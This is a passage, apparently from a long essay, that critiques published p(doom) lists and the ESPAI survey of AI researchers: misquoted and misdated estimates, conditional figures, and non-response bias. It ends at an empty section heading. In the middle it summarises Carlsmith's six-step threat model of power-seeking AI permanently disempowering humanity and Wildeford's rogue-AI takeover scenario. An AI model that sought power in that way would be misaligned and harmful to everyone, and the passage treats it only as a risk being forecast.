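Leike's range is also 10–90%, but he gave it by agreeing with his interviewer, who had guessed at a personal p(doom) of more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." Taking midpoints would put both Leike and Karnofsky at 50%, a figure neither gave in these sources.

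LeCun's entry, below 0.01%, comes with the comment that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. The number looks like somebody's poor conversion of that comparison into a probability. Asteroids about ten kilometres across, the size that killed off the dinosaurs, hit Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance in any one century is about 0.0001%, a hundredth of the limit in the table.

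LeCun has since told Axios that any guess is a wild one but that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Scribner, September 2026). If a compiler put the chance of nuclear holocaust at 1%, the resulting upper limit on his p(doom) would be 10,000 times as high as the one from his asteroid comparison. LeCun evidently thinks the risk is very small, but his comparisons don't establish how small.

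Wikipedia's table lists Altman and Hassabis at ">0%". The footnotes quote Altman as calling the risk "big enough to take seriously" and Hassabis as calling it "worth researching really carefully". These remarks are more informative than the entries, since almost everyone on the list would agree that the probability is above zero. Anyone who treats ">0%" as 0% in a calculation would also give Altman and Hassabis the same value as Andreessen, even though they both take the risk seriously.

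Roko Mijic, who is known for a thought experiment about a vengeful AI, posted on X that his p(doom) was "negative 50%". Editors of Wikipedia's article *P(doom)* listed him at between −60% and −50%, in a row that appears in a March 2026 copy but is no longer in the table. A probability can't be below zero, so Mijic was probably joking, or suggesting that AI would reduce the danger humanity faces from other causes.

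### Second-hand figures

A reporter's account can be a good source if it quotes enough of what the speaker said, but a list can still copy the wrong number from it, as Bengio's entry shows. In July 2023 ABC News quoted him as having arrived at "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic". The reporter also listed some of the reasoning behind the figure, starting with a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. The March 2026 copy of *P(doom)* cites the same article but gives Bengio's p(doom) as 50%, apparently because somebody mistook the chance of human-level AI for the chance of catastrophe. By December, the editors had changed it to 20%.

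LeCun's case is worse, because the TechRadar article behind his entry has no quotation to check.

Experts can also misreport one another. In the video where he gave his two figures, Hinton said Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, rejects this in a footnote, saying that 99.999% would be "an insane degree of confidence".

Hinton and Musk have cited each other. In March 2024, according to TechRadar, Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity and that he "probably" agreed with Hinton that it was "about 10% or 20% or something like that". TechSpot reported that Hinton later said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Musk that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of taking over. They may have reached this range independently, but a reader who sees it beside both names shouldn't assume they did.

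### Lists that record more

Globaia's compilers avoid several of these problems by marking the outcome each person had in mind and dropping figures they couldn't trace to the speaker's own words. As a result, several prominent people have no dot on the chart. Hovering over a row shows the original wording, date and source. A dashed arrow marks an estimate that its author has revised, and a hollow marker shows a second figure from the same source, which would suit someone like Hinton.

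The compilers also refuse to infer a number from strong language. Under that rule, they would quote Altman's "big enough to take seriously" rather than list it as ">0%". These standards make the chart sparser, since the compilers must leave out even a genuine figure if nobody can find where the person said it.

AI Impacts, which runs the ESPAI, has also compiled individual estimates in *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, written mainly by Jeffrey Heninger. It contains 25 estimates from 15 people and records the year, the exact event, the source, and whether the figure is the person's latest best guess. Conditional estimates have separate rows. Adam Gleave, for example, put the chance of AI causing a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount and 10–20% in the best case. He gave all three estimates in one conversation in 2019, and a list with one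 number per person could include only one of them.

AI Impacts also shows how two people built their estimates. Joseph Carlsmith split the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

1. People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at a feasible cost: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80%.
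3. Systems that don't seek power in harmful ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage: 65%.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Joe Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" multiplies six probabilities, 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, to get about 5%. Soares used the same steps and reached 77%. The inputs are still guesses, but readers can see which ones Carlsmith and Soares disagree about, which is impossible with a percentage from a podcast.

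Peter Wildeford instead added up the probabilities of separate scenarios by 2100. A rogue AI gaining lasting control of the world contributes 13 points, and people using AI to seize power contribute 4. Another 7 come from a future in which AI largely shares human values but people create an existential catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds. With 1.2 points for the two scenarios in which AI brings about human extinction, the total is 25.2%. On a curated list, this would be a p(doom) of about 25%, and many readers would take it as a one-in-four chance that everyone dies. Wildeford's figure for that was about one in 80. (He has since revised his estimates.)

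The table is an early draft, covers only people who work on AI safety, and was last edited in December 2023. The source for Wildeford's latest figure is a Slack channel and a private conversation, which outside readers can't check. The 10% listed for Christiano from 2019 is his estimate of how much worse the future is, on average, because of failures to align AI, not a probability of disaster. Either a 10% chance of losing all the future's value or a certain loss of a tenth of it would produce that figure.

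### Grading the sources

A simple scale can separate well-supported entries from weak ones by grading how reliably each entry reports what the person believed when they spoke. Even a very bad forecast can get an A if it is reliably reported.

| Grade | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| A | The person's own words contain the number and define the outcome and the period or condition |
| B | The person's own words contain the number but leave the outcome or the period unclear |
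| C | The person's own words are available, but a compiler derived the number from them |
| D | The cited source has the number without the person's own words |

Christiano's entry gets an A because he wrote the estimate down, defined the outcome and gave a time limit. Wikipedia's editors explain most of this in their footnote. Rounding his 46% to 50% hardly matters, because he said the estimate could move by 16 percentage points from one day to the next.

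Hinton's entry gets a B. His words are on video and the editors record both of his figures, but he didn't define the existential threat or give a date. Amodei's entry gets a weaker B. We know exactly what he said, but "really, really badly" could mean many different outcomes, and the 10% at the bottom of his range needs a different citation.

Karnofsky's entry is a C because he wrote the post but was describing other people's overconfidence. LeCun's entry is a D, which would rise to a C if an editor cited LeCun's own comparison with an asteroid, and to a B only if he had given the number somewhere.

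Musk's entry gets a B because Wikipedia's editors cite a news article about his March 2024 remark, in which he borrowed Hinton's range and gave no time limit. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, includes a March 2025 exchange in which Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%", and when Cruz asked for a timeframe, he said five to ten years. Citing that exchange would raise the entry's grade to an A.

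## Outdated, revised and disowned figures

In Wikipedia's table, Shane Legg's estimate of 5–50% is dated 23 May 2025, but it comes from a LessWrong interview that the table's own citation dates to 17 May 2011. An editor retrieved the interview on 23 May 2025, and somebody evidently copied that date into the table, so a figure more than 15 years old looks about 18 months old.

The interview is part of a series that Alexander Kruel started in 2011, according to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. Kruel introduced Legg by citing his 2008 doctoral thesis and didn't mention DeepMind. Wikipedia's editors describe Legg as co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, so readers will naturally assume that he already had that experience when he made the estimate. His words were "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Around the time Google bought DeepMind, someone tried to ask Legg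 whether his opinion of the risks had changed since 2011, and he replied that they weren't doing any media.

### Three dates for one estimate

A listed estimate can have three dates: the statement date, when the person gave it; the publication date, when an article with the estimate came out; and the retrieval date, when an editor opened the article. Only the statement date shows how old the opinion is. The publication date is only the latest the person could have made the remark, and reporters often repeat remarks from years earlier. The retrieval date shows little more than that the page was still online.

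Wikipedia's table has a single date column, and editors have put all three kinds of date in it. Better dates are available for at least seven entries.

| Person | Date in Wikipedia's table | What happened on that date | Better date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg | 23 May 2025 | An editor retrieved the interview | 17 May 2011 |
| Ord | 8 October 2023 | ABC News repeated the estimate | 2020 |
| Andreessen | 19 June 2024 | An editor retrieved a New Yorker article | 11 March 2024 |
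| Hinton | 27 June 2024 | METR released its video | April 2024 |
| Christiano | 3 May 2023 | The Independent reported the estimate | 27 April 2023 |
| Mann | 22 July 2025 | An editor retrieved a podcast | 20 July 2025 |
| Leike | 12 July 2023 | Nothing relevant (day and month swapped) | 7 December 2023 |

AI Impacts traces Ord's 10% to his 2020 book *The Precipice*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) dates Hinton's question-and-answer session to April. Leike's correction is the only one that gives an entry a later date. Some of the better dates are still publication dates, so the remarks may be older. Andreessen, for example, could have given his 0% well before the New Yorker printed it.

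Other dates look doubtful but are hard to correct. Amodei's range of 10–25% is dated to his September 2025 interview with Axios, but only the 25% comes from that interview. PauseAI had listed him long before then, so the lower end is probably older. LeCun's figure is dated to the TechRadar article, whose writer most likely took the figure from PauseAI.

### How old the entries are

Thirty of the 39 entries in Wikipedia's table are dated. On 5 December 2026, their median age was 21 months by the listed dates and 23 months after the seven corrections. The two middle entries after the corrections are Nate Silver's from January 2025 and Emad Mostaque's from December 2024. The whole increase comes from correcting Legg's date, the only correction that moves an entry across the middle, in his case from the newer half to the older half.

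The figures from the other nine people (Khan, Krueger, MacAskill, Musk, Newton, Roose, Shear, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky) are undated. Editors could date some of them from the sources they already cite. The Fast Company article dates Newton's, Roose's and Yudkowsky's figures to December 2023 at the latest, and Musk and Yampolskiy gave theirs in March 2024. Including these five raises the median age to almost 25 months.

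Only five entries are from 2026. Four of them (Hubinger, 15, Irving and Aaronson) come from the seven weeks after Coxon's resignation, when Axios was reporting an "online panic" over p(doom). The newest figures therefore mostly date from a burst of publicity, while many of the older ones date from the first wave of interest in 2023.

Journalists also repeat old figures, sometimes without dates. In September 2026, Scribner gave undated estimates for Yampolskiy, Musk and Amodei, so readers could not tell that Yampolskiy's was over two years old.

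### How PauseAI's page has changed

Old copies of PauseAI's page show that its compilers rarely revise an entry. One copy, saved in September 2025, contains much older text, which still lists Leike at OpenAI, though he left in May 2024, and uses the 2022 round of the ESPAI. The compilers probably wrote that version, which names 16 people, in the winter of 2023–24. The list grew to 19 people by November 2024 and 22 by May 2026, with Mostaque, Hoffman and Silver the latest additions, and nobody was removed between one copy and the next.

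The compilers did make two large changes between the first two copies. Hinton started near the bottom, with a note that his figure was the chance of extinction within 30 years if AI went unregulated. By November 2024 he was in the middle of the list, with the note "Recently said 'Kinda 50-50' on good outcomes for humanity." Christiano moved from below Amodei to above Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland. His earlier note already included his estimate of 50% once human-level AI arrived, so the compilers probably just ranked him by a different figure. Someone comparing the two lists might wrongly think he had become much more worried.

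The order of the 19 people hardly changed between November 2024 and May 2026. In May 2026, Hinton's note still began with "Recently", although the remark was at least 18 months old.

Outdated job descriptions also suggest that nobody has checked some entries for some time, though they don't make the percentages wrong. In May 2026, PauseAI still listed Lina Khan as head of the FTC, LeCun as working at Meta, and Christiano as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. All three descriptions were in the PauseAI copy from November 2024, when they were accurate. Khan left the FTC in January 2025, LeCun now runs his own company, AMI Labs, and the government renamed the institute in 2025.

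An estimate can be old even when the person's job title is up to date. Wikipedia's editors correctly describe LeCun as formerly at Meta and Christiano as formerly at the institute, but LeCun's estimate dates from 2024 and Christiano's from 2023.

### People who changed their estimates

Wikipedia's editors list Dan Hendrycks's p(doom) as above 80%, as of December 2023, and add in a footnote that it was about 20% two years earlier. A list compiled in 2021 and never updated would have understated his estimate by about 60 percentage points by 2023. His current entry is now three years old, so it may be outdated too.

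Joseph Carlsmith's revision is the clearest documented case of an author replacing a published figure. His six-step calculation in 2021 gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. In 2022 he put it above 10%. Both estimates cover the same outcome and deadline, so he had changed his mind. AI Impacts keeps both in its table and marks the older one as out of date.

Most apparent revisions are harder to interpret because the outcome being estimated changed too. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave 50% for existential risk from AI in 2020 and 25% for an "AI coup" in 2023. Stuart Armstrong, another AI risk researcher, went from 33–50% in 2014 to 5–30% in 2020, but the wording also differed. In 2023, Scott Aaronson gave a 2% chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. Wikipedia currently lists his range as 5–50%, but this covers any way humans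 might doom themselves with AI playing a causal role. The increase may reflect much greater worry or just a much broader question.

Vitalik Buterin's figure rose from 10% to 12%. The increase is weak evidence of a change in his view, because people's estimates can vary by more than two percentage points from day to day, and the earlier figure was specifically for an AI takeover.

### What Bengio has said since 2023

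Yoshua Bengio's 20% dates from July 2023. He has spoken about the risks many times since, but has given no obvious replacement. At the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. In May, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his warning that extinction could come within ten years.

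In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview recorded in April, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" was unacceptable to him. He was describing how much risk he would tolerate, but a careless compiler could easily mistake this for an estimate of 1%. He was discussing a design for safer AI, which might have lowered his p(doom) even as the evidence of dangerous behaviour raised it. Nobody can infer his current figure from these remarks.

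Bengio's 20% estimate rests partly on an assumed 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, which may well be out of date. If he now put that chance at 80% and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise in proportion, to 32%, assuming the catastrophe he had in mind could happen only after AI reached human level.

### Christiano's new estimates

Wikipedia's 50% figure for Christiano comes from an April 2023 post, and he has published new figures since. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on 9 September 2026, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He cautioned that these numbers were subjective beliefs and did not come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

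The two figures imply that he expected the danger to grow. The chance of getting through the first year is 96%, and the chance of getting through all three is 85%. If the first year goes well, the chance of getting through the next two is therefore 0.85 ÷ 0.96, or about 88.5%. The risk over those two years is about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year, compared with 4% in the first year.

Two months later Christiano sounded more alarmed, opening the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped the real risk was lower because governments might intervene. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes the "high risk" sentence and a warning about the next six to 12 months, but omits the coin-flip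 estimate and its condition. Field also identifies Christiano only as formerly of OpenAI, though he had joined its board in September.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then asked him for the risk of a takeover in the next six to 12 months. He answered that it is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives a more definite figure than his answer did.

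Christiano probably raised his one-year estimate somewhat in the two months between his 4% and 10% figures. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and to METR's finding on the speed of progress at Anthropic. The size of the increase is unclear, because if he was talking about orders of magnitude, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%. It is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%.

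Wikipedia's table still gave Christiano's figure as 50% in December 2026, although an editor had retrieved his 2023 post on 7 October, four weeks after he published the new estimates. Replacing the 50% with 15% would arguably be worse, because it would make him appear much less worried than before. The 50% covers several kinds of disaster in the ten years after someone builds powerful AI, while the 15% covers loss of control in the three years from September 2026. A careful compiler would list both, with their dates and the periods they cover.

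Even a careful compiler has to keep updating its list, however. AI Impacts' table, last edited in December 2023, still marks a 2019 estimate as Christiano's most recent, although his well-known post came out in April 2023. AI Impacts does warn readers to treat the estimates as "glimpses of their thinking at that moment".

### Surveys age too

The most widely cited survey and tournament results are older than the typical dated entry on Wikipedia. The XPT ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers answered the third ESPAI in October 2023. Even the fourth round, from December 2024, was about two years old by December 2026. The survey of safety researchers on PauseAI's page dates from 2021.

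Publication can add a long delay. The 2023 ESPAI results took about three months to appear, but the 2024 results did not come out until 2026. AI Impacts was still promising them "soon" in its methods FAQ of 31 October 2025, which was still the newest post on its blog on 12 May 2026. Anyone who treats the 2024 results as current is reading opinions that predate two years of rapid progress.

Expert forecasts can change quickly. AI Impacts reported that the expected time until AI reaches human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question, between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were only fourteen months apart. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both surveys, so one forecast can change a lot without a similar change in another.

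The passing of time alone matters much less. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts 78 years in the XPT's forecasting period, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2100, and almost four of them have passed. If the yearly risk were constant, a 3% forecast for the whole period would now be about 2.85% for the remainder. A far bigger concern for anyone using the XPT today is what the participants would have said had they known about the AI systems of 2026.

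Surveys have the advantage that all the answers in a round come from roughly the same time, and the researchers report when that was, so readers can work out what the respondents could have known. Frequent surveys also reduce the problem of outdated answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a panel that answers questions every month.

A list that mixes figures from different years can make people who agree seem to disagree. Suppose everyone in a field raised their p(doom) from 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2026. A list with half its figures from each year would have a mean of 15% and appear to show two camps, although everyone agreed in both years. Adding people to a list can also change its mean, even if nobody's opinion has changed. Adding Irving at 50% raised the mean of Wikipedia's table, and adding the person listed as "15" at below 1% lowered it.

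## How the largest survey samples AI researchers, and what it found

The 2023 round of the ESPAI was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) has since covered more than 4,000 researchers, but the ESPAI is still the usual source for claims about how likely AI researchers think extinction is.

### Whom AI Impacts invited

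Grace and colleagues' sampling frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues: the three most prestigious machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), two conferences that cover AI more broadly (AAAI and IJCAI), and a machine-learning journal (JMLR). The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked.

Unlike the compilers of p(doom) lists, Grace and colleagues invited researchers regardless of fame, so a doctoral student with one publication got the same invitation as a famous professor. Many respondents were fairly new to their area of AI, having worked in it for a median of five years.

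The sampling frame also omits philosophers who study AI risk but publish outside the sampled venues, and engineers who train models at OpenAI or Anthropic but publish nothing. The ESPAI is therefore weak evidence about opinion inside the leading AI companies, which is what Coxon and Marks were describing in September 2026.

In 2022 the team invited only a random half of the authors from NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey added four venues, which could have changed the results by itself, but the participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

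### How the 2023 round ran

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. An email about extinction would have attracted people who worry about it and put off people who find the idea silly. However, the invitation named the organisers' institutions and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could have found out more.

Grace and colleagues tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They put the email addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. People offered payment were substantially more likely to respond, so the team extended the offer to everyone, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. They estimated that the questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. The main invitations went out on 15 October, four reminders followed, and the survey closed on 24 October.

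Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. The other 2,778 answered at least one question, which gives the 15% response rate. About 95% of them reached the end.

No respondent saw every question. The team put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that they could cover more topics without making the questionnaire longer. They also gave random groups different wordings of the same question. Random groups of this size should hold similar opinions on average, so a large gap between their answers is almost certainly a framing effect.

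Some of these effects were very large. The team asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked one group for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, among other levels, and the answers put it 17 years away. They asked another group for the chance within fixed numbers of years, and those answers put the 50% point 34 years away. When the team asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

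### What respondents said about extinction

Respondents got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all of them also answered a question on the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The medians and means in the table are from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares in the last column are from Grace and colleagues.

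| Version | Key words | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | "future AI advances causing" extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | The general wording plus "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
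| Long-run impact | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column in one place as people who gave more than 10%, and elsewhere as people who gave "at least" 10%. "At least" must be right, because if 51% had given more than 10% to the loss-of-control version, its median would be above 10% instead of exactly 10%.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be likelier than extinction from AI in general. Yet people whose question included a few extra words about loss of control gave a median twice as high. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Reading about a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. No individual was inconsistent, since each saw only one version.

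In the long-run question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should, if anything, have raised their estimates. But the mean for the worst outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% in the general version. This is probably because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the worst one.

Respondents favoured round numbers. In the general version, at least half answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% chose a number in between. If a few more people had chosen 10%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%.

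On the long-run question, the mean probability of an extremely good outcome was 23%, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% may therefore expect AI to turn out well, which a list that gives only the 5% doesn't show.

Of the 671 respondents who were asked, 55% attributed concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Since 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, some must have held both views.

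### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts published the newest ESPAI results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents had again published at top AI venues, and the subtitle summarizes their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.

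Globaia reports a 10% median for this round from a question with no date, so the question can't be the 100-year version. The loss-of-control version already had a median of 10% in 2023, so the apparent doubling from 5% is real only if the new figure comes from the general version or the long-run question.

Even if the median really doubled, researchers might not have become twice as worried. If the 10% comes from the general version of the question, the share of respondents giving 10% or more may only have risen from 47% to just over half. A rise to 10% in the long-run median would reflect a larger shift, because the share giving 10% or more on that version was 38% in 2023 and would have had to grow by about 12 percentage points.

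The median can also stay the same while opinion changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. Tracking whether researchers are becoming more worried therefore requires the mean and the share above a threshold as well as the median.

The response rate may have been much lower in the newer round. Grace writes in AI Impacts' methods FAQ that only a handful of people "out of tens of thousands" used a link in the 2024 invitation to explain why they were declining. If the team invited at least 20,000 people, the 1,580 respondents would be less than 8% of them.

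### The people who did not answer

In the 2023 round, 85% of the people with working addresses did not take part. About 1,230 respondents gave 10% or more to one of the three extinction questions. The share of all the researchers AI Impacts reached who thought the risk was that high could therefore be anywhere from 7%, if everyone who didn't answer would have given less than 10%, to 92%, if they all would have given 10% or more. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about how they would have answered.

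Paul Christiano worked through a less extreme case in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an illustrated summary of the results. If researchers who give at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a survey result of 40% would correspond to a true share of only about 20%. For example, if 180 of 1,000 researchers are worried and 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the other 820, then 54 of the 136 replies, or about 40%, come from worried researchers.

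A much smaller difference in participation could lower the 5% median. In the long-run question, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 42% put it lower. If the first group were 1.4 times as likely to take part, the two groups would be equal in size among all the researchers invited. With any greater difference, the true median would be below 5%.

Grace says that a 15% response rate is typical or better for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but rates fall as invitation lists grow, and about 10% is normal for lists of more than 20,000. Grace puts the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4%. These comparisons are fair, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

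#### Drop-outs

Few unworried people can have started the survey and left because they disliked the questions about extinction, since 95% of respondents reached the end and, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace also calculates that in the worst case, where the missing people were all the least worried, the medians would still be 5%.

That calculation leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of people putting it at 5% or more would drop from 58% to 49%, just enough to pull the median below 5%. This is very unlikely, since many of them were probably busy, but 58% is not far above half.

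#### Differences between groups

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to respond, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The $50 offered for responding probably appealed more to students than to well-paid engineers or busy professors.

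Such differences distort the results only if the groups disagree. Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5% on extinction. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of the sample. People who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America, so underrepresenting them makes the survey understate concern. The effect is probably small, because about 39% of the respondents whom the team sorted by region had taken their first degree in Asia, and correcting for their lower response rate would raise that to about 46%.

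Seniority made little difference on most measures. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same share as in the whole sample. The share was lower, at 48%, among those with at least 20 years in their field.

These comparisons rule out some large errors, but they cover only what a researcher's public profile reveals. Two academics of the same age, sex and nationality can disagree completely about extinction, and the more worried one may be more likely to reply. A difference in response rates of a factor of 1.4 would be enough to bring the median below 5%, and the team found a larger difference than that between industry and academia.

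#### People who had thought little about the subject

Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to take part, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance or more, 53% of the other respondents would have done the same, so the median without them would still be at least 5%.

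A better test uses the respondents who had thought about those impacts only "a little" or "very little". The questionnaire illustrated "very little" with "I can't remember thinking about this". Such people would hardly spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote their views on AI risk, and most of them would not have recognised the organisers. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. (People who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher answers.)

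This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the 5% median, but it can't exclude a milder and more widespread bias. A researcher who considers all long-range forecasting worthless might ignore an email about the future of AI progress, whether or not it mentioned risk. A researcher who finds such questions interesting might answer, and might also be readier to take extinction seriously, even without having thought much about it before.

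The test also makes the 5% harder to interpret. If people who can't remember thinking about a subject say 5%, they may mean little more than "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

Opinions do sometimes affect who takes part. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they were declining, 12 replied, and two said they declined partly to prevent what such research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve self-selected people are far too few to estimate how often this happens. Grace suggests paying some invited researchers much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. If many more people took part and the median stayed at 5%, non-response bias would be a far smaller worry.

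### Criticisms and Grace's replies

Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to the survey's framing and to its links with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and in which many people regard AI as a leading threat. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the survey. Both support work on AI risk. Grace and colleagues also have ties to some of the people on the p(doom) lists, and they thank at least five from Wikipedia's table for their help: Hendrycks, Kokotajlo, MacAskill, Silver and Tegmark.

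Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to the respondents. Grace argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then feel obliged to funders to reintroduce it.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate distortion, but it doesn't address the possibility that people who already take extinction seriously will ask about it more often, and in ways that seem natural to them. However, the questions and anonymised answers are public, and the team registered its plans before analysing the data, so critics can check for themselves. Half the respondents also got questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any that mentioned extinction.

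Another worry is that recipients recognised the organisers and guessed the topic. In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos and affiliations in the invitations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Every combination got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders, though Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment. Similar response rates also don't prove that the same kinds of people replied, since a logo could attract some worried researchers while driving away a similar number of sceptics. Better evidence against this worry is that the 2016 round, when AI Impacts was almost unknown, had the same 5% median for an extremely bad outcome.

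#### Only 149 answers

The 2022 round had 738 respondents, but only 149 answered the general version of the extinction question. Grace explains that the software randomly offered each version to only some respondents, so the low count doesn't mean that most people refused. Another 162 answered the loss-of-control version. A random group of 149 is small but not biased. If half of all respondents would have given a probability of at least 10%, the share doing so in a group that size would usually fall between 42% and 58%.

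Drop-outs could have affected the extinction results more in 2022 than in 2023. In 2022 only 73% of respondents finished the survey, and the extinction question came near the end. In 2023 very few dropped out, and thousands of people, about 95% of all respondents, answered some version of the question. However, the median for the general version was the same in both years, even though it received almost nine times as many answers in 2023.

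#### Extinction and disempowerment

The questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which Grace considers one of the survey's weaknesses. The team chose the broader wording to include any outcome that would effectively end humanity's future, even if people survived, so it is unclear how much of a respondent's 5% is for extinction. Grace thinks the fraction may be low, because some respondents' comments described other disasters and AI researchers often seem more concerned about things other than extinction.

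A coherent respondent can't give extinction alone a higher probability than either extinction or disempowerment. The 5% is therefore an upper limit on what the median respondent to the general version would have said about extinction alone, and that answer could have been far lower.

#### Are the numbers worth collecting?

Some critics doubt that respondents mean the small percentages they give, partly because in one experiment lay people gave far lower answers after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and wants to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. This reply is persuasive about respondents who already had a tiny figure in mind, but less so about those who had no figure before they saw the question.

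Others, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, think that nobody has a sound basis for such estimates. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but defends collecting them because they show that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction. More than a thousand published AI researchers gave a figure of 10% or higher, so the finding holds under almost any amount of non-response bias. People used to say that nobody in the field was worried, which would have been reassuring to the public if it were true.

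### How the press has misread the results

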